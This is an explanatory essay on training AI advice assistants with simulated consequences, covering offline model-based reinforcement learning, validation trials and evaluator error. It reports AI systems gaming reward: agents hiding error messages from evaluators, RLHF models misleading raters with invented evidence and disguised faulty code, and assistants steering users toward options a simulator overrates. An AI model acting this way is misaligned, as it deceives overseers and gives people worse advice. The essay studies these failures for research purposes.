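Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, train a policy from a fixed set of records, without any new trials. Both discourage actions whose results the simulator can't predict reliably. *MOReL* (2020) divides combinations of situation and action into known and unknown. An unknown combination ends the simulation and earns a penalty, so the policy learns to avoid it. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, in practice, MOReL treats a combination as unknown if the predictions of any two models in an ensemble differ by more than a threshold. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOPO lets the simulation continue but subtracts a penalty from the reward.

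A simple version for advice would be

adjusted value = average value − λ × largest disagreement,

where λ sets the degree of caution. With λ = 1, the pension withdrawal is worth 0.52 − 0.30 = 0.22. If the simulators' estimates for ordinary advice differ by only 0.05, it is worth 0.45 and ranks higher. With a threshold of 0.2, MOReL's rule would reject the withdrawal outright.

The drift penalty in RLHF only keeps an assistant close to its original answers, whether or not the simulator is accurate about them. A penalty for disagreement between simulators targets simulator errors more directly, as long as the simulators don't all make the same mistake.

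Pessimism can deprive people in unusual situations of useful advice. Someone with a rare illness may need advice on which the simulators disagree, but an assistant trained with a large penalty might offer only something safe and generic. Developers could instead send such cases to a human expert. It is also harder to decide which situations count as known for a language model than for a robot. For a robot, a situation is known if the records contain enough similar movements. A language model may have been trained on thousands of articles recommending a career change without learning how many of the people who made one were glad two years later.

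### Short simulations from real starting points

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limited exploitation by keeping simulations short. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It lets the current policy act in the real environment and records what happens.
2. It trains an ensemble of models on the records.
3. It picks situations at random from the records and simulates a few steps from each.
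4. It improves the policy using the simulated steps.

The policy can still learn long tasks from short simulations that don't reach the end, because the algorithm also learns to estimate the total reward that will follow from any situation.

A physics program again stood in for reality. With a learned model, a four-legged figure performed as well after 300,000 steps in that program as it did after 3 million with a leading method that used no learned model. For a hopping figure, increasing the learned model's simulations from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but using a single step throughout kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps worked less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. Janner and colleagues saw little sign that training exploited the learned model's errors. The hopper's predicted and actual scores were closely related, and the predictions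 tended to be too low across the tasks.

The researchers' first worst-case bound implied that the best number of simulated steps was zero, so theory alone did not support using short simulations. They could justify them only after measuring how quickly the model's errors grew as the policy changed. The errors grew more slowly when the model had more data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends the method by adapting the simulations to where the model is reliable.

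Li and colleagues' shopping test showed that restarting from real data also helps in text. For career advice, the simulator could start from people's actual situations 3, 6 and 12 months after a job change and predict only the next few months from each. Statistics on similar people would give an estimate of what usually follows.

This still needs steady real follow-ups. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that such training often uses 5 to 20 times as much simulated data as real data, but it describes the real data as essential for correcting the model's bias. If the same ratio applied to advice, the 11,000 simulated comparisons that Liang and colleagues collected per assistant would call for 550 to 2,200 real ones. Follow-ups also go out of date as the assistant changes, because they describe people who received an earlier version's advice. Janner and colleagues could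 collect new data within minutes, but a new version's 12-month results take a year.

### Why people are harder to simulate than robots

Jakobi and colleagues thought the Khepera robot was simpler to simulate than many others, and they expected their approach to become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

A robot also obeys the same physical laws on every trial, so engineers can repeat a measurement until they trust it, or return the robot to its starting point and try a different program. If someone resigns after getting advice from an AI, nobody can return them to the day before and give them different advice. A second person isn't an exact substitute, because their savings, family and temperament will differ.

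People can also change their behaviour because of a prediction. Someone who hears that they will probably abandon a budget within a month may keep to it out of stubbornness, or may not bother to start. Widely used advice can also change the conditions a prediction depends on. Suppose a simulator fitted to past records correctly predicts that retraining as an electrician leads to well-paid work, because electricians are scarce. If an assistant trained on that prediction persuades enough people to retrain, the shortage will end and the prediction will no longer be true.

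## Checking simulated consequences against observed ones

Researchers can measure the effect of advice by giving different answers to two similar groups of people and seeing which group does better. Comparing the measured difference with a simulator's advance prediction shows how far to trust the simulator. No published trial seems to have tested a simulator's predictions about advice this way. However, there are trials of AI advice whose results a simulator could have tried to predict, and studies of how well models predict the results of other experiments.

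### How to design a sound test

Suppose developers want to check a simulator's predictions for people with credit card debt who receive either the strict budget (A) or the automatic monthly payment (B). A sound test takes five steps:

1. The developers run the simulator on every participant's message with each answer and record its predictions, such as how much debt the person will have paid off after a year. They also decide in advance which outcome to measure and how large an error to accept.
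2. They check that the outcomes will occur after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't have read about them. Any new trial meets this condition.
3. They assign A or B to each person at random, so that on average the groups differ only in the advice they receive.
4. After a year, they find out how much debt everyone has paid off, including people who ignored the advice.
5. They compare the predicted difference between A and B with the observed difference.

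The last step compares differences because a simulator can describe people realistically and still be wrong about what advice changes. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on 11 psychological interventions about climate change. Three small, older language models simulated each participant. On a scale from 0 to 100, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, close to the error of simple regressions (23 to 24). But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions'.

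Making the simulated people more realistic could make these estimates worse. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the error in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people did, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. One problem was that the simulated people acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those that GPT-4o-mini simulated.

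Checking predictions of small differences between answers requires a large trial. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that if the accepted error is 0.10 standard deviations (SD), even a perfect simulator can't pass a standard test unless the trial has more than about 540 people in each group. With fewer people, the trial's uncertainty is larger than the accepted error. For an accepted error of 0.20 SD, the minimum is about 136 people per group.

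Random assignment also allows a test that is closer to what training needs. By chance, about half the participants will receive the answer that the simulator ranked higher for them. If its rankings have predictive value, these people should pay off more debt than the other half. Following the rankings should also lead to better results than giving everyone B, since the simulator could pass the first comparison by always ranking B higher if B is better on average.

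### Dropout, self-reports and missing outcomes

A trial can give the wrong result if some participants drop out. Suppose 1,000 people receive answer A and another 1,000 receive answer B, and 200 people in the A group and 300 in the B group end up in financial trouble. Everyone replies to the follow-up survey except 200 of the people in trouble in the B group, who want nothing more to do with the assistant. Among those who reply, 20% of the A group but only 12.5% of the B group (100 of 800) are in trouble, so B looks better.

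Bank records would avoid this problem and would be more reliable than people's own accounts. People may misremember what they did, or claim to have followed advice because they think they should have. Self-reports can also reintroduce the flaw that simulated hindsight is supposed to remove. If an assistant has convinced someone that a bad investment will recover, that person may still tell researchers a year later that the advice was good. Chen's study of sales conversations used payments verified by the matchmaking service, which are more reliable than self-reports.

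Even perfect records can't show what would have happened if a person had received a different answer. Randomly assigning answers makes it possible to estimate the average difference in outcomes across a group, but not the difference for any one person. Comparing people who followed the advice with people who ignored it would reintroduce confounding.

### Trials of AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, then talked for 20 minutes with one of nine versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, assigned at random. Eight versions gave advice on the chosen topic and covered every combination of three features: instructions to put safety first, instructions to give actionable advice,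 and access to the participant's personal details. The ninth discussed hobbies and interests instead.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. Among those whose advice a language model had rated as high-stakes, more than 60% said so. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed its advice. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, so dropout can't have distorted these figures much. If none of the missing people had followed the personal advice, the 75.6% would fall to about 72%.

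The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the conversation about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). The advice also doesn't seem to have harmed a minority of people, because about 6–8% of each group got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety.

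The trial also shows why researchers shouldn't measure the benefit of advice by comparing followers with non-followers. People who said they had followed the personal advice improved by 0.11 more than those who hadn't, but the gap was even larger in the hobby group, at 0.17. People who follow suggestions, or who say they do, may simply be more likely to report feeling better.

A simulator would have had to predict that about three quarters of people say they follow the advice, and that the advice still makes almost no lasting difference. The second prediction may be harder for a language model, because the stories it writes may end too neatly. An evaluator who read such stories could rate the personal advice above the hobby conversation.

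However, a simulator that always predicts no effect would have got the main result right. Predicting the differences among the eight versions that gave personal advice would be a harder test, and closer to comparing two versions of an assistant. Of the three features that varied, only access to personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. A simulator would have to identify that feature and predict that its effects were small.

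These results cover one short conversation with an older model. Participants reported their own behaviour, and a filter replaced replies it flagged as harmful before anyone saw them. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none.

A trial of a well-being chatbot for students included a comparison group without the chatbot. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges either to use an app called Flourish or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks to students about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others (by 0.33 standard deviations), and their loneliness had fallen more. The app had no significant effect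 on depression, anxiety or stress.

This doesn't contradict the UK trial. The students used the app about three and a half days a week instead of once, and any friendly attention might have helped them more than a place on a waiting list. The evidence is also weaker, because most of the significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 and the study measured many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app, and a third holds shares in it. The two trials show that a simulator's prediction that a chatbot helps needs to specify what the chatbot is compared with. A simulator might correctly predict a benefit over a waiting list but wrongly predict the same benefit over another conversation.

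### Predicting the results of experiments

Most of the evidence on whether models can predict the effects of interventions comes from experiments unrelated to AI advice. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. The later version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), reports that correlations remained high for results unpublished at GPT-4's cutoff. They were lower in 15 "megastudies", large experiments that test many interventions at once, but still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

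GPT-4's predicted effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. Shao and colleagues tested the predictions against a guess of "no effect" in 156 comparisons from these experiments. A prediction passed if it was reliably within 0.20 SD of the human effect. GPT-4 passed in 58 comparisons, but "no effect" also passed in 42 of those, and random noise around zero would have passed in about 61 of the 156. The evidence of GPT-4's skill comes from the other 16 comparisons, where it passed and "no effect" failed. Noise would be expected to do this in only 1.6.

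Much of the error was easy to correct. GPT-4's squared error was only 10% lower than if it had always predicted zero, but 66% lower after Shao and colleagues multiplied all its predictions by a single factor estimated from the other experiments. But the right factor may differ between models and questions. In a test of the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, telling people how many others support action on global warming changed real people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 SD, but simulated people's by only 0.065 SD.

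The study closest to the five-step design is by Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. Six models read the plans for economic experiments, without access to search, and predicted effects that researchers first published after the models' cutoffs. Nearly all of the experiments assigned people at random. GPT-6 Astra made 862 predictions for 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards, with a median error of 0.053 SD. The table compares its squared error with those of two simple rules:

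| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

Some of this error comes from the published effects, which are themselves estimates. On the 538 questions where Vivalt could subtract that uncertainty, the error was 0.015 for Astra and 0.038 for always predicting zero. The models also gave ranges that should contain 80% of the results. These contained between 75% and 83% for every model except GPT-5.1, the oldest.

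Leaked results probably don't explain this success. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared early, and the models still predicted better than the average of the other papers after she removed up to half of the papers they had predicted best. Selection is a bigger concern, because only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions from the plans had a closely matching result that Vivalt could use. Experiments with longer descriptions tended to be easier to predict, and a real request for advice contains far less information than an experiment's plan.

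The models in this study also stated each effect directly instead of simulating people and comparing their outcomes. Telling a story can make a forecast less accurate. A developer might therefore get better rewards by asking a model how the effects of two answers differ than by rating one story about each, but nobody has tested this on advice.

### Accurate averages and inaccurate individuals

Predictions for individual people are much worse. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used people's answers to more than 500 questions to build "digital twins", language models that each imitate a particular person. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a twin's response and the real person's averaged only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for a model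 given only demographic details, 0.734 for one given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

The correlation of 0.85 measures how well GPT-4 distinguished strong interventions from weak ones, while the correlation of 0.20 measures how well the twins distinguished one person from another. A person's response depends partly on what is typical of similar people and partly on mood, luck and facts missing from the prompt. Averaging over 1,000 people shrinks these individual differences to about 3% of their usual size, so a model that has learned only what is typical can predict the average well but individuals poorly.

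Averages aren't always accurate either. The twins' average response differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about the error you would get from surveying only ten people.

Predicting the average effect of advice is enough when the same answer is best for nearly everyone, but not when the best answer differs between people. Suppose that, compared with answer B, answer A makes half of people better off by 1 and the other half worse off by 0.6. The average gain from A is 0.2, so predictions of averages alone would favor giving everyone A. If a simulator could also predict which people A helps, only they would get it, and the average gain would be 0.5. This requires predicting interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on language models as interviewers, cites a replication of 154 psychology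 experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

A simulator can also match a group for the wrong reasons. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a game with their neighbours in a network. In each round, every player chose whether to cooperate or act selfishly. Of nine models, the researchers chose the one whose overall level of cooperation was closest to the human players'. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as the human players' had.

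The individual players were less realistic. In one network, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players, while simulated players cooperated in 29.1%, with a standard deviation of only 7. The simulated players also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random brought some of the patterns closer to the human ones but didn't correct these responses. Advice changes the situation people respond to, so a simulator with the wrong decision rules may reproduce what people usually do and still mispredict how they react to advice.

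### Correcting many simulations with a few real outcomes

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of using real data to support simulations. The first is to show that simulated and real results agree in one setting, then rely on simulations alone in a similar setting. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploration, such as choosing which ideas to test on people, but it can't rule out a systematic error in the new setting. The second is to collect some real outcomes in the new setting and use them to correct the simulated ones.

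A common method for this is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it estimates the average outcome as

average of all simulated outcomes + average of (real − simulated) for the people followed up.

Suppose developers simulate both answers to the debt question for 10,000 people, then follow up a random 100 who received A and a random 100 who received B. The invented figures are the average amounts of debt paid off after a year:

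| | Budget (A) | Automatic payment (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all 10,000 people | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Simulated, the 100 people followed up | $2,100 | $1,500 |
| Real, the same 100 people | $1,300 | $1,400 |
| Correction | −$800 | −$100 |
| Corrected average | $1,200 | $1,500 |

The simulator ranked A first, but the corrected averages put B ahead. The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, because the real outcomes reveal the bias.

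The developers could also use the 200 real outcomes alone, so the benefit of adding simulations is a more precise estimate. With a very large number of simulations and the best possible weight on them, n real outcomes are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

real outcomes without simulations. Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes among people who received the same advice. With a correlation of 0.8, 100 real outcomes are worth 100 / 0.36, or about 278. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only about 110.

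The weight given to the simulations matters when the simulator is poor. The simple version in the table gives them full weight. If simulated and real outcomes vary equally and their correlation is 0.3, 100 real outcomes combined with the simulations give only as much precision as about 71 real outcomes alone, so the developers would do better to ignore the simulator. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several methods of this kind improve precision in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between real participants and predictions.

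A simulator that predicts average effects well may still add little precision, because ρ measures how well its predictions track differences between people. At the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, 100 real outcomes combined with the simulator's predictions give about as much precision as 104 real outcomes alone. The correlation could reach 0.8 for an outcome that is easier to predict, such as how much of a balance someone pays off, which may depend strongly on their income and starting balance. But a simple regression on those two numbers might then predict it as well as a language model.

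The correction also requires that the people followed up are a random sample of everyone in the simulation. If those who failed to pay off their debts don't reply, the correction will be too small. It also applies to averages. It can show that one assistant, or one kind of answer, is better than another, but it doesn't correct each of the thousands of comparisons used in training.

### When the assistant changes

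A successful test of a simulator covers only the kinds of advice people received during the test. In the pension example, the assistant at first recommended an early withdrawal in 1% of its answers. In a trial with 1,000 people, about ten would receive that recommendation, too few to reveal that the simulator overrates it. After training against the simulator, the assistant could recommend early withdrawal in 36% or more of its answers. The simulator's average error would then be much larger, even though the simulator itself had not changed.

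Developers could reweight the old results to match the new assistant's answers, but ten people would then represent 36% of the cases. If the old assistant never gave a certain answer, there would be no results for that answer to reweight.

Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found a similar problem in models that predict human behaviour from written descriptions of experimental tasks. Predictions that had passed standard checks could be wildly wrong under new experimental conditions, and sometimes reversed the true relationship. A validation can also become outdated even if the assistant stays the same. Bickley points out that a company can change or retire its model without notice, so developers whose simulator runs on such a model may no longer be using the one they tested.

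A full trial of every new version would be slow and expensive, so developers could concentrate on the answers that training has made much more common. If the share of answers recommending early pension withdrawals rises from 1% to 5%, developers could stop training and randomly assign several hundred people who ask about pensions to receive the old answer or the new one. They could then compare the two groups' tax bills to see which answer was better before the new one became the assistant's usual advice.

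## Whether simulated hindsight removes evaluator error or moves it

Trials take months, and developers have to choose a training signal before the results arrive. An assistant trained on immediate feedback learns from an evaluator's mistaken forecasts, and simulated hindsight replaces these with a simulator's. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight is better even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the assistant can't influence the inaccuracies. They kept a strong form of this claim in the 2026 version, arguing that the benefit holds even if the assistant's own model supplies the outcomes.

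### The independence argument

The argument depends on three assumptions:

1. The simulated state of the world does not depend on what the assistant said.
2. What the assistant said affects the outcome only through what the person then chooses to do.
3. The evaluator rates the outcome, not the conversation.

If all three hold, two answers that lead to the same choice get the same score on average, even if one of them raises false hopes. With immediate feedback, the answer that raises false hopes would probably score higher.

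Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a theorem that makes this more precise. In a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to the agent's reward. Immediate feedback creates a path from the answer to the person's hopes and then directly to the rating. Simulated hindsight removes that path but leaves a longer one, which runs from the answer to the person's hopes, then to their choice, the simulated outcome and finally the rating.

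An assistant therefore still has an incentive to influence what people believe whenever this changes what they do. It could earn a reward for lying to someone who then makes a good decision. None of the three assumptions implies that the simulator ranks the choices correctly, and if it overrates one, the assistant earns more reward by leading people to it.

### Advice the simulator has to read

The first assumption is easy to satisfy when the advice is about which television to buy. The simulator needs only the product table and the letter of the option the customer bought, so its input doesn't have to include the sales pitch.

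Suppose someone with a bad knee asks for a marathon training plan. The simulator has to read the plan to predict what happens to the knee, and a remark that the plan is gentle on the joints may affect the prediction. In Kaddour and colleagues' software tests, a plausible but wrong solution similarly misled a model.

Another model could first reduce the plan to distances and rest days, much as GPT-5 Mini reduced financial advice to dollar amounts. That would remove the reassurance, but it might also remove a warning to stop if the knee hurts.

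Hiding the whole conversation from the simulator can also hide facts it needs, because the person may mention a knee injury only when the assistant asks about injuries. Developers could show the simulator only the person's messages, but people often repeat what the assistant told them. If the person writes, "Since this is safe for my knee, I'll start tomorrow," the simulator still sees the assistant's claim that it is safe.

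### Conversations that matter in themselves

Someone finds a lump and has a doctor's appointment in two weeks. One assistant explains that most such lumps are harmless and describes the examination. Another lists the cancers it could be. The second answer may cause two weeks of fear, but the person keeps the appointment and gets the same diagnosis either way, so a simulator that predicts only the diagnosis gives both answers the same score.

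Such effects can be real and short-lived, like the slightly lower well-being that Luettgau and colleagues measured right after conversations about personal problems.

In Liang and colleagues' formal model, a person's mood can affect what they do, but the reward depends on the state of the world and the person's action and preferences. If developers also counted the person's mood as part of the outcome, the assistant would have a reason to say that the lump is certainly nothing, since that would make the wait calmer.

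Farquhar and colleagues would call something like a frightened person's mood "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. They recommend giving an agent no incentive to control delicate things, but say this is safe only if those things are also stable enough that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Their example is a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A frightened person's mood is probably less stable, so an agent with no incentive to control it could still harm it through side effects.

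### Evaluators who read the conversation

The RLHS experiments did not fully satisfy the third assumption. The evaluator saw the conversations with both stores as well as the outcome, and was prompted to judge which store's service was more satisfactory. The criteria in a separate prompt for ratings from 1 to 5 included accuracy, relevance and a smooth interaction, but not how the purchase turned out.

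Suppose an evaluator raises the score of an outcome by as much as 0.1 if the assistant was charming. A charming answer that leads to an outcome worth 0.60 can't score higher than a plain one that leads to 0.75, but it can score higher than one that leads to 0.65. Training can then reward charm over a better outcome when the two outcomes differ by less than 0.1.

Hiding the conversation from the evaluator would prevent this, but it would also hide lies that happened to do no harm. If an assistant recommends the right television and falsely adds that it supports HDR, a customer who doesn't care about HDR still gets a good outcome. Developers would need a separate check to discourage such lies.

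### An overrated supplement

Training can make advice worse even if all three assumptions hold. Suppose someone who sleeps badly can either take a supplement or keep a regular bedtime. The supplement is really worth 0.3 and the regular bedtime 0.5. The simulator values the bedtime correctly but puts the supplement at 0.6, perhaps because the people it helped wrote about it more often. The simulator knows only which option the person chose, and the evaluator sees only the outcome. The assistant could give three answers:

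| Answer | People who take the supplement | Simulated value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a regular bedtime, mentions the supplement | 20% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Recommends the supplement, makes only true statements | 70% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Claims that the supplement works for everyone | 95% | 0.60 | 0.31 |

An assistant that starts with the first answer can learn to give the second without becoming dishonest. It might say that some users report sleeping better, that a month's supply is cheap, and that nobody needs a prescription. These true statements then lead the person to make the worse choice.

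The third answer scores highest because its exaggeration persuades more people to take the supplement, which the simulator overrates. If the simulator valued the supplement correctly, the order would be reversed. So whether simulated hindsight discourages this lie depends on the simulator's accuracy, which the independence argument was supposed to make unimportant.

### Evaluators with partial information

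*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what assistants learn from evaluators who see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean an installation failed or the agent never tried it.

A visible failure costs 5 points and not trying costs nothing. A hidden failure costs 5 + r, where r is the extra harm of concealing it. If an evaluator who sees an empty log suspects a hidden failure with probability p, the expected cost is p × (5 + r). Hiding errors therefore pays if

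p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 5, the agent learns to hide errors if the evaluator's suspicion is below 50%. Simple simulated agents switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the agent's work looks better to the evaluator, and the evaluator overestimates it more. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent makes its work worse to avoid being underestimated, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator observes, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

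Liang and colleagues say their problem differs from this one because Lang and colleagues don't consider how a person fares after the interaction. But an evaluator with simulated hindsight also has only partial information. In the supplement example, the evaluator knows what the person chose but has only the simulator's prediction of how they slept. When the assistant switches from the first answer to the second, the average overestimate rises from 0.06 to 0.21, and the simulated value rises too. This meets Lang and colleagues' formal definition of deceptive inflation, even though the assistant said nothing false.

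Overjustification could also occur. If a simulator underrates waiting for minor back pain to pass, an assistant might learn to recommend an unnecessary scan because a clear result makes the simulated outcome look better.

Lang and colleagues also describe an ideal case that favours simulation. An evaluator who knew exactly how an agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly about the effects, could give correct feedback on average without observing anything. A perfect consequence simulator would make this possible, but a real one only approximates that ideal.

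### How the two kinds of error compare

No study seems to have measured an evaluator's errors and a simulator's errors on the same advice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, show how large evaluators' errors can be on other tasks. Paid participants had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared their judgements of the models' output before and after RLHF:

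| Task | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after RLHF | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 |

The models' output became hardly any more correct. Each question had two possible answers, so evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than chance. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators would probably have done better with more time.

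Evaluators tend to be swayed by how an answer sounds, so an assistant can win them over with a confident case for almost any option. A simulator that isn't given the conversation tends instead to favour particular choices, such as those that work in a typical story or match common intuition. Raters' individual mistakes also partly cancel out, whereas a simulator that overrates a supplement, for example, does so in every comparison.

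The strongest point in favour of simulation is that an assistant can't introduce new errors into a fixed simulator that never reads the conversation. Training can only lead the assistant to make greater use of the errors already there. In the supplement example, the simulator always overrates the supplement by 0.3, and the average error grows only because more people take it. In Wen and colleagues' study, by contrast, training the models made people worse at judging their answers.

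One of Liang and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, true utility was lower with PPO (−0.71), which keeps generating new answers, than with DPO (−0.51). With simulated hindsight, the two algorithms did equally well. But they also differ in other ways, and the shopping task gave the simulator few chances to make errors.

A simulator is also easier to audit than a human rater, because developers can rerun it with one detail changed and compare its written predictions with records of what happened. Raters usually don't state their forecasts. Inspecting the assistant's internal activations instead may not work. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations. The probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did no better than chance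 on the errors their own models had learned to disguise.

Whether simulator error or evaluator error is easier to correct depends on the cause. Once developers discover that a simulator has the wrong tax rule, they can supply the right one for every later prediction. To correct its prediction about the supplement, they may need a clinical trial. Evaluators can do better with more time or more facts, and developers can also allow for what the evaluators believed. Lang and colleagues tested the latter in four toy cases where standard training had learned the wrong policy, and it produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices fitted more than one set of preferences, so no amount of feedback could identify the right one. They also proved that small mistakes about an evaluator's beliefs do little harm when there is no such ambiguity.

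### When simulated hindsight is a net gain

Almost any simulator will rank some pairs of answers in the wrong order, as the theorem on exploitable simulators implies, and so will any human evaluator. Simulated hindsight is a net gain if it leads to fewer of these inversions than the evaluator would make unaided, with more weight given to inversions between answers whose real values differ greatly. The count has to use the answers the assistant gives after training, because those are the answers people will receive.

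Suppose an evaluator puts 25% of all pairs in the wrong order. With a simulator's help, the figure is 10% for most pairs but 80% for pairs in which one answer recommends the supplement. Before training, such pairs make up 5% of the total, and simulated hindsight is clearly better:

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80% = 13.5%.

If training raises their share to half, it becomes clearly worse:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%.

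A developer who ran the comparison only before training would choose the wrong method.

The case for simulated hindsight is strongest where an assistant has much to gain from overselling and the simulator can look up the facts that decide the outcome. Shopping meets both conditions, and the method helped real people there. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as models do, because a simulator has to be capable but doesn't have to be aligned with anyone's goals.

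The case against simulated hindsight is strongest for advice whose results appear slowly or defy intuition, particularly if the assistant and the simulator have learned the same mistake. An experienced doctor might reject a sleep supplement at once, but hesitate after reading a convincing simulated account of someone who took it and slept well. For questions like this, developers may get a better training signal by asking the doctor before showing any simulated outcome.
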